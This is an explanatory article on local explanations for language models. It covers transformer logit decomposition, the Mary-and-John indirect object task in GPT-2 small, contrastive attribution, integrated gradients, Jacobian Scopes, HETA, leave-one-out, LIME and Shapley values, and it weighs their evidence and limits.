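# Local explanations in language models: finding which inputs and components drive a prediction

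## What it means to localise a single prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A local explanation describes why the model gave one output on one input. Most methods for explaining an output try to localise it, meaning they look for the input words or the parts of the network that were responsible for it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach behaviour localisation and treats it as one of two main branches of interpretability research on these models.

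People want local explanations mostly when an average over many predictions doesn't help them. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) give the example of a medical system that advises a clinician on whether a patient should have surgery. The clinician can't tell from the system's good overall record whether a particular recommendation was based on the symptoms or on some irrelevant cue in the notes.

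### How a transformer produces a token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write a paragraph, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. "A single prediction" means one such step.

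Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, to which every later part of the network adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the embedding step, the network applies a stack of layers, each with two blocks.

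The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At position $i$, a head assigns a weight $a_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights sum to one, and a head "attends" to the positions where they are large. It then adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the residual stream at position $i$, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix. A second learned matrix, $W_{QK}$, determines the weights by comparing the stream at $i$ with the stream at each $j$. So one matrix governs where the head looks and the other governs what it copies.

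The MLP block (also called a feed-forward network, or FFN) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the resulting vector back to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

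Every block only ever adds to the stream, and multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum. The logits therefore split into one term per component:

$$\text{logits} = x^0_n W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h}_n W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l_n W_U$$

Here $x^0_n$ is the embedding of the last token, $a^{l,h}_n$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the last position, and $m^l_n$ is the output of that layer's MLP block at the same position. Each term is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, so each head makes its own contribution to the logit of a token such as "Mary".

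The equation has two limitations. First, transformers normalise the stream before the final multiplication (an operation called LayerNorm), which divides the vector by a measure of its own size. That size depends on all the terms at once, so the split is exact only if we hold the divisor fixed. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for an interpretability software library, treats the step as approximately linear. The second limitation matters more for what follows. The sum includes only what components add at the last position, so it omits a head in an early layer that acts at another position, even if the prediction depends completely on that head.

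### The Mary and John prompt

Much of this literature uses one small task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Over 100,000 such sentences with varying names, places and objects, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

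The other half of the probability went to other continuations. The TransformerLens notebook lists the top predictions for a similar prompt, "After John and Mary went to the store ...". "Mary" came first, with a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. The next three were "the" (15.38), "John" (15.35) and "them" (15.25), each with a probability of 4 to 5%.

"Why did the model predict Mary?" is therefore several questions, one for each alternative to "Mary". Comparing "Mary" with "John" means explaining how the network tells the two people apart, and the repeated name is the obvious clue. Comparing it with "the" means explaining why the model predicts a name rather than a phrase like "the cashier". A head that raises the scores of both names equally would help explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "the", but not why it prefers "Mary" to "John".

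Researchers deal with this by comparing the prediction with a fixed alternative. On this prompt they usually measure the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the variant above it is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John". Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale, but the constant cancels in the difference. The logit difference also splits into component terms as the logits do, with $W_U$ replaced by its "Mary" column minus its "John" column.

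Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, made the general case for contrasts using the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". A standard gradient-based explanation of "barking" puts most of the weight on "from", the word just before it. This is reasonable, since "from" rules out every verb that does not end in "-ing", but thousands of verbs still fit. When the explanation contrasts "barking" with "crying", it highlights "dog", and when it contrasts "barking" with "walking", it highlights "stop". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same idea to a different kind of score, which measures how much each input token contributes to the final logit difference.

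The researcher chooses the foil, Yin and Neubig's term for the rejected alternative, and that choice limits what an analysis can find. It can also add an irrelevant effect to the result. In GPT-2 small, for example, a constant in the final normalisation raises "John" by about 1 logit relative to "Mary" in every sentence, apparently because John is the more common name. The TransformerLens notebook cancels this effect by pairing each prompt with a matching one in which the other name is correct.

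### Words, representations and components

Localisation can aim at three targets, and the same prompt gives a different sort of answer for each.

First, a prediction can be localised to input tokens. In the notebook's prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.34. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the difference to −3.20, so with the rest of the sentence fixed, that word determines which of the two names the model favours.

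One can also localise a prediction to a representation, the residual stream at a given layer and position. This vector soon stops representing only the word at its position. By the upper layers, the stream at the final "to" holds information that attention heads have moved there from the names, so finding that this vector matters is different from finding that the word "to" matters.

Finally, a prediction can be localised to components, such as heads, MLP blocks, single neurons, or the learned features that some methods use instead of neurons. Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero. They found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 add most to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", while 10.7 and 11.10 reduce it. They call the first three name mover heads, because these attend to a name and copy it to the output, and include them in a circuit of 26 heads.

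Localisation takes the model's weights as given and examines how the model used them to process a particular input. Ferrando and colleagues describe a separate line of work, training data attribution, which traces a prediction back to the training examples that most influenced it, to explain how the weights came to be what they are.

Knowing where something happens also doesn't tell us what happens there. Ferrando and colleagues therefore distinguish localisation from information decoding, the study of what a representation contains. Wang and colleagues had to do both. They first located four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads could have been passing on either the identity of the name, "John", or the position where "John" first appeared. Further experiments varied the two separately and showed that both have an effect, but that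 position has the greater one.

The usual decoding tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as positive or negative sentiment, off a representation. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, a probe that works well shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so it cannot by itself locate the cause of a prediction. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, list probing among their localising methods. The primer's division is safer for single predictions because it separates where the network encodes information from why it gave a particular answer.

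### One prompt and the next

A global explanation describes how a model, or a part of it, behaves across many inputs. Wu and Barez distinguish local from global work by purpose, with local work tracing how a model answers one query and global work examining how it carries out a skill. The name mover results above are global because Wang and colleagues averaged them over many sentences, so they do not establish what head 9.9 did on any one sentence.

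A finding on one prompt may not hold on another. An attention head's weights are fixed, but its attention pattern and output depend on the input, and a small edit can change them. Wang and colleagues used prompts in which Mary and John go to the store and John then gives Mary something. Between the two events, they inserted a second mention of Mary, such as "Mary had a good day". The average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. An extra mention of John in the same place did not cause a similar drop.

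The same components may do different work on different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, depending on whether the person who receives the object is named first or second in the opening clause. Head 9.9 appeared in both groups, but the signals that steered its attention differed markedly. They seemed to mark "the second item in a parallel pair" when the recipient came second, and were vaguer cues about sentence structure when the recipient came first. Another language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups followed the surface wording of the prompt more than the order of the names.

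*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) appears to take the opposite view, that circuits are stable structures in the weights and the same components operate whether the names are Mary and John or Alice and Bob. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because swapping Mary for Alice doesn't change the order of the names, and Franco and colleagues also find many components and signals shared across prompts. Head 9.9 may well matter in two prompts for different reasons.

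Conversely, a component may matter on this prompt because it matters for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports removing the circuit for each of six tasks and measuring the damage to the other five. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks overlapped heavily, and removing one did no more harm to its own task than to the rest. Except for addition, even the components found in only one task's circuit were not strongly specific to that task. Circuits made of individual neurons, however, were specific to their tasks. So if ablating a head destroys the preference for "Mary", one still has to check whether it also destroys the model's English in general.

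### Four meanings of "responsible"

The verb "to be responsible for" hides at least four different claims about a word or component. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Claim | What one would observe on the Mary and John prompt | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to it | A tiny change in its value moves the logit difference | Gradients |
| It adds to the output | Its own term in the sum favours "Mary" over "John" | Splitting the output into contributions |
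| The output needs it | The logit difference falls when it is missing | Deleting or changing words; ablating a component; patching in its activation from a counterfactual prompt |
| It suffices for the output | The logit difference survives with little else left, or returns when this alone comes back | Keeping only some words; running a circuit alone; patching an original activation into a counterfactual run |

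A graph that traces a prediction through features links many contributions, so its edges are initially evidence for the second claim. Researchers have to intervene on the model to get evidence for the third or fourth.

These claims come apart in practice, and the simplest case needs no experiment. The 12 heads of one layer in GPT-2 small add their outputs to the same vector. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a head's output is therefore identical for all 12, including any head whose output on this prompt happens to be close to zero. By that measure the model is equally sensitive to every one of them, though their contributions may differ enormously. (Multiplying the gradient by the value itself, as several methods do, moves the score towards the second claim.)

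The name movers are the best-known case. They make the largest direct contributions in favour of "Mary", so they are responsible on the second reading. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Someone who relied on ablation alone would miss the heads that normally do this copying.

Redundancy also means that a component can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one fires. In GPT-2 small, knocking out any single MLP block except the first left the model able to do the task, but knocking out all the later blocks together made it fail. Testing these blocks one at a time would therefore miss the output's dependence on them as a group.

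People overstate sufficiency more often than any other claim, partly because something always stays in place during the test. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a prompt with other names, restores one activation from the original run, and the model predicts "Mary" again. That activation is sufficient given everything the two prompts share, including the grammar, the shop and the act of giving. The circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference with every MLP block intact and the remaining heads fixed at their average output on similar sentences. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show that the 26 heads can do the task on their own.

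### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of this assumes that an explanation should describe the model rather than merely satisfy the reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished these aims as faithfulness and plausibility, terms the field still uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. In that situation, a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome.

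Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users do better at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

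Some respectable work breaks this rule. Yin and Neubig scored explanations by whether they picked out the word that grammatically determines the answer, such as "teenagers" for the choice of "themselves" over "herself" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". Contrastive explanations did better on this test than ordinary ones, some of which did no better than random scores. But the model could instead take the plural from "many" or "were", and a faithful explanation would then lose marks for reporting it. The test therefore shows that contrastive explanations are more plausible, because they agree better with linguists, but not that they are more faithful. The Mary and John prompt carries the same risk, because readers expect a heat map to highlight the second "John" and may accept one that does without checking whether the model relied on that word.

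Jacovi and Goldberg do not think perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation simplifies, so there will always be inputs on which it departs from the model's computation, and they call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular model and task, a neighbourhood of similar inputs, or even a single input. Measuring it for a single input would suit local explanation well, because a method that fails in general could still be trustworthy on the prompt at hand. However, there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis largely about this problem, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only test it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary from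 one task or model to another.

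## Evidence from gradients

One can ask how fast an output, such as the logit of "Mary", would change if one of the numbers in a token's embedding changed very slightly. The answers for all the numbers in that embedding make up the gradient of the output with respect to the token:

$$g_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t}$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding at position $t$ and $f$ is the single number the researcher wants to explain. The gradient has one entry for each entry of the embedding. If the gradient's seventh entry is 2, then adding 0.001 to the embedding's seventh entry raises $f$ by about 0.002.

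Gradients are quick to compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains these networks, gives the gradient for every token in one backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) reports 0.027 seconds for one such pass, compared with 0.069 seconds for running the model forwards. Backpropagation can also give the gradient for any activation inside the network, which lets researchers approximate activation patching without running every patch.

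However, a small change to a token's embedding doesn't correspond to any change in the text. Only tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings, so a vector very close to the embedding of "John" doesn't represent any word.

### From a vector to a score

A heat map needs one number per token, so the gradient vector has to shrink to a single score. The simplest way is to take its size. Yin and Neubig add up the absolute values of its entries, the L1 norm:

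$$S_{\text{norm}}(t) = \lVert g_t \rVert_1$$

Liu and colleagues use the ordinary Euclidean length instead. Multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$, this length gives the largest change in $f$ that any nudge of length $\varepsilon$ to that embedding could cause. Either way, the score is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish words that favour "Mary" from words that count against her. Yin and Neubig left gradient norm out of their user study partly for this reason.

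The other common score, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself:

$$S_{\text{input}}(t) = g_t \cdot e_t$$

The gradient-times-input score, $g_t \cdot e_t$, is the dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding, and it can be positive or negative. It estimates how much $f$ would fall if the embedding were replaced with zeros, and the estimate would be exact if the model were linear. The name isn't used consistently. Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors entry by entry and then take the length of the result, which discards the sign.

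Both scores have a contrastive form. Yin and Neubig replace the output for one token with the difference between the target and the foil:

$$g^*_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial e_t}\left(q_{\text{target}} - q_{\text{foil}}\right), \qquad S^*_{\text{norm}}(t) = \lVert g^*_t \rVert_1, \qquad S^*_{\text{input}}(t) = g^*_t \cdot e_t$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so the contrastive product is just the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". With the norm, one has to subtract first and measure afterwards, because two long gradients that point the same way can leave almost nothing between them.

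Yin and Neubig compared the contrastive and non-contrastive forms on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). For most methods, the advantage of the contrastive form grew with the distance between the predicted word and the word that grammatically determines it.

### When the output is flat

Suppose a prompt contains two clues, each of which is enough for the model to reach its answer. A toy function captures the situation:

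$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

With both clues present, the input is $(1, 1)$. The sum is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a small change to either input doesn't change $f$. This is called saturation, and it makes the gradient zero for both inputs, along with gradient norm and gradient times input. Yet $f$ rises from 0 at $(0,0)$ to 1 at $(1,1)$, so the inputs must account for the increase.

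Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treated such cases as a basic defect. They required that if an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the prediction differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients break this rule. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts at the baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

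$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $f = \min(2\alpha, 1)$. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance each input moved, which is 1, gives each input a score of 0.5.

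The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly the change in $f$. This holds in general and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

In a language model, $i$ indexes individual entries of the embeddings. Adding up the scores of a token's entries gives the token's score and preserves the total. Liu and colleagues instead take a norm over the entries' scores, which does not preserve the total.

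In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the true value, so the method requires that many gradient calculations rather than one.

Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted two networks with identical outputs on every input to receive identical attributions. Integrated gradients meet this condition because they use only the derivatives of the overall function. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by special rules, does not meet it.

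### The path and the baseline

The even split in the toy example comes partly from the path. If we raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1 first and $x_2$ afterwards, $f$ reaches its maximum before $x_2$ changes, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_2$ gets all the credit, and both paths satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line by arguing that it is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that it always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this history and provides four replacement sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

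Averaging over several paths is a reasonable alternative. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every order. On the toy function it also gives 0.5 each. On $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley-Shubik splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

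The baseline matters more, because integrated gradients explain why the output differs from the output at the baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image and recommend checking that the model's score for it is close to zero. For text, they suggest an all-zero embedding.

A zero embedding is a poor equivalent of a black picture because a black picture is still a picture, while no sentence consists of zero vectors. The model also may not be neutral at a zero embedding. A language model assigns probabilities to the whole vocabulary for any input, and a single logit has no natural zero. Comparing two logits doesn't guarantee neutrality either. GPT-2 small has a built-in preference of about one logit for "John" over "Mary", so it may not score the two names equally even when the input contains no information.

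Liu and colleagues examined gradients along the path from the zero baseline in LLaMA-3.2, a family of small models from Meta. Near the baseline, at $\alpha \approx 0.01$, the gradient was overwhelmingly concentrated on the first few tokens and decayed roughly exponentially with position. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to weight the earliest tokens heavily regardless of content. The gradients there were also large, so they dominated the integral. Further along the path, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and". In their example, the model described a person as "liberal", and the plain gradient highlighted "Columbia" in the prompt. Integrated gradients gave so much weight to early tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

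Using a real sentence as the baseline avoids meaningless vectors at the baseline end of the path, but not between the two ends. It can also make the attribution trivial. Suppose the baseline for the earlier prompt about the shops is the same sentence with its second "John" changed to "Mary", which lowers the logit difference by 6.54. Every other token is the same at both ends of the path, so its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. The second "John" must therefore receive the full 6.54, regardless of what the network computes internally. This is correct, but we already knew it from subtracting the two logit differences.

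*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* called the choice of baseline an open research question, and it still seems to be one for text. Proofs also show that an attribution can satisfy completeness and still be misleading about the model's behaviour.

### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues go back to the plain gradient and vary the thing being explained. Let $y$ be the final residual stream at the last position, after normalisation. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial e_t$ records how every entry of $y$ responds to every entry of token $t$'s embedding. They choose a direction $v$ in the space of $y$ and score each token by

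$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

One backward pass is enough for all tokens, and the choice of $v$ determines what the score means.

In the logit version, called Semantic Scope, $v$ is the unembedding vector of one target token. The score is then the Euclidean norm of the gradient of that token's logit, so this version is the same as an older method, written in new notation. Setting $v$ to the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John" would make the score contrastive.

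Fisher Scope concerns the whole probability distribution over the next token. The usual measure of how far one distribution departs from another is the KL divergence, but its gradient is no use here. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and cannot go below zero, so its slope at that point is always zero. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature, which the Fisher information matrix describes:

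$$F = W^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix, here with one row per token, and $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. The leading eigenvector of $F$ is the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the distribution most, and Fisher Scope takes it as $v$. This discards a good deal. On 1,000 passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, that one direction carried on average about 37% of the total sensitivity, and the top ten together about 65%. Including as many as 256 directions improved the results of their ablation test only slightly, however.

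Temperature Scope measures how much each token influences the model's confidence. If $y$ becomes longer without changing direction, all the logits spread apart in proportion and the distribution becomes sharper. The method therefore sets $v$ to the direction of $y$, so a token scores highly when small changes to it lengthen or shorten $y$. Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts made of numbers, where the model's forecast often forms a bell curve over neighbouring values and the length of $y$ controls the curve's width.

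They tested all three on six models. The first task was LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context, and the second was German-to-English translation. For each task, they took 1,000 passages, replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. The table gives the average fall for LAMBADA and then for translation. A larger fall means the method picked out tokens that mattered more.

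| Model | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic Scope | Fisher Scope | Temperature Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 / 0.30 | 1.19 / 1.04 | 1.28 / 1.04 | 1.30 / 1.06 | 1.32 / 1.08 | 1.32 / 1.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.61 | 1.12 / 0.77 | 1.16 / 0.78 | 1.17 / 0.80 | 1.17 / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 / 0.25 | 1.71 / 1.36 | 1.72 / 1.35 | 1.68 / 1.24 | 1.77 / 1.38 | 1.86 / 1.38 |
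| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 / 0.20 | 1.39 / 1.12 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.34 / 1.01 | 1.41 / 1.15 | 1.55 / 1.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 1.56 / 1.36 | 1.64 / 1.30 | 1.67 / 1.39 | 1.66 / 1.29 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 / 0.18 | 1.50 / 1.34 | 1.70 / 1.17 | 1.78 / 1.06 | 1.81 / 1.20 | 1.78 / 0.99 |

The best Scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in ten of the twelve comparisons. On translation, the result for Qwen2.5 1.5B was inconclusive, and integrated gradients clearly won for Gemma-3 4B. The winning margins were small, between 0.03 and 0.16. In each comparison, Liu and colleagues chose the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods using the same passages on which they then compared them, which gives the Scopes a slight advantage.

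Every gradient method beat random choice by much more than the methods differed from one another. Plain gradient norm, in the Semantic Scope column, beat gradient times input in six cases and lost in the other six.

The results also depend on what replaces the missing tokens. When Liu and colleagues used the embedding of a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all twelve cases. But the methods became almost indistinguishable on Gemma-3 1B, where every method produced a fall of 0.80 or 0.81 on LAMBADA, compared with 0.63 for random tokens.

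Fisher and Temperature Scope did well without being given the correct token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that shift the whole distribution are usually the words that its most likely predictions depend on. These versions are therefore useful when many continuations would be acceptable. However, they cannot explain why the model ranked "Mary" above "John", because neither name enters the calculation separately.

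### HETA and second derivatives

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) try to fix the flat-region problem. The gradient gives a function's slope at a point, and the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, gives the rate at which the slope changes. For example, the gradient of $x^2$ is zero at $x = 0$, which suggests that $x$ is irrelevant, but the second derivative is nonzero and any step away from that point changes the output.

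HETA scores token $i$'s influence on the target token at position $T$ as

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is the curvature term, $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token $i$, and both weights are normally 0.5. The factor $M_i$ estimates how much information attention carries from token $i$ to position $T$. HETA is a hybrid of gradient and masking methods, since $I_i$ is computed by masking the token.

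Nobody could write out the full Hessian for a long prompt, so Pramanik and colleagues estimate the curvature with random vectors $r_k$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert H_{ii}\, r_k \rVert_1$$

$H_{ii}$ is the block of second derivatives that involves only token $i$'s own embedding. The paper's theoretical appendix defines the term over all tokens, which would capture interactions between two words, but the estimator leaves those interactions out.

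Using second derivatives doesn't fix saturation. At $(1,1)$ the toy function is flat in every direction, so its first and second derivatives are all zero. Masking either input alone leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. HETA would therefore give both inputs a score of zero, while integrated gradients give each 0.5.

The argument also fails for smooth functions. Pramanik and colleagues cite $\log(1 + e^z)$, whose gradient nearly vanishes when $z$ is very negative, but its second derivative vanishes at the same rate. They also criticize integrated gradients using an example in which the whole path lies in a flat region, but the output is zero at both ends, so there is no change to attribute.

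The case for HETA therefore rests on its test results, on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On Soft-NC, a measure of how the output shifts when the input is perturbed according to the scores, HETA reached 10.3 with the model GPT-J on a task about long-range dependencies, compared with 2.05 for the best of the nine other methods. On a more traditional deletion score, with the same model and task, HETA reached 0.60, a rival called GiLOT 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.52. HETA's lead was fivefold on Soft-NC but only 0.01 on the deletion score, which suggests that the size of the Soft-NC lead is largely due to how that measure works.

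Another headline result is hard to accept as printed. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs by joining an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by its attribution on the relevant words minus its attribution on the story. Attributions sum to one within each paragraph and HETA's are never negative, so its score cannot exceed 1, but the reported scores run from 4.25 to 5.10. In addition, two other language models chose the relevant words, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

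Ablations of HETA give mixed evidence for its curvature term. Replacing the term with squared gradients lowered a deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52, so curvature seems to add information beyond the gradient. But in a separate comparison averaged over the four models, removing curvature did less damage on all six measures than removing either the masking term or the attention factor. The full method is also slower, taking 455 seconds on 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens, compared with 240 seconds when using squared gradients.

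Most tests of HETA and Jacobian Scopes so far come from their developers, who also chose the competing methods and the settings. The broad finding that gradients locate influential tokens far better than chance seems reliable, but the rankings among methods need outside replication.

### Small changes and missing words

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the prompt. Removing a word to see whether it was needed is a large change, so we can estimate its effect from the gradient only by assuming that the slope stays constant.

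Pramanik and colleagues give some idea of how well that assumption holds. They replaced the contributions of individual tokens inside the network with those from a reference run and measured how much the correct answer's log-probability dropped. Token rankings based on plain gradients correlated with rankings based on the actual drop at 0.41 on GPT-J and 0.40 on Llama-3.1 70B. These correlations are high enough to help decide which words to examine first, but too low for gradients to replace the experiment.

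Integrated gradients cover a large change, from the baseline to the full prompt. But they fade all the tokens in together, so the score for one word doesn't measure how the output would change if only that word were missing. In the toy example, each input gets 0.5, yet removing either one alone changes nothing. For the second "John", a large gradient shows that the preference for "Mary" is sensitive to that embedding, but finding out what the model would predict without the word requires removing it and running the model again.

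## Evidence from changing the input

Removing a word and running the model again requires no access to weights or gradients, so it also works on commercial models that return only token probabilities.

First, divide the prompt into $n$ units, which may be words, sentences or whole documents. Let $N$ be the full set of units, and let $v(S)$ be the output, such as a logit difference, when the prompt contains only the units in $S$. Leave-one-out deletion scores unit $i$ by

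$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The method takes $n + 1$ runs of the model, one for the full prompt and one for each unit removed. Because it never removes two units together, two words that carry the same clue can both score zero.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove many words at a time. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single input. A program makes many copies of the text, each with a random subset of its words, and runs the model on every copy. It then looks for one weight per word so that adding up the weights of the words present predicts the output:

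$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing, $f(z)$ is the model's output on that copy, and $w_0$ is a constant. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original $x$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly that weight falls as the distance $D$ grows. To keep the explanation short, the program picks at most $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, then fits the final weights for only those words.

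Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The original text version represents a document as a bag of words, which records whether a word occurs but not where. Removing "John" from the Mary and John prompt would therefore delete both mentions, even though they have opposite roles. Explaining the prediction on that prompt requires treating each position as a separate unit.

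The linear fit can also be poor. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful sparse linear model if the output is highly non-linear even near the original text, and they suggest reporting the fit's quality to the user. They considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the proximity weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

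### Shapley values and two small cases

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, scores a unit in the same way as the Shapley-Shubik method, by averaging the change it makes to the output over every order of adding the units:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change from adding unit $i$ to the units in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so they satisfy completeness. The proofs of the limits of completeness therefore apply to Shapley values too.

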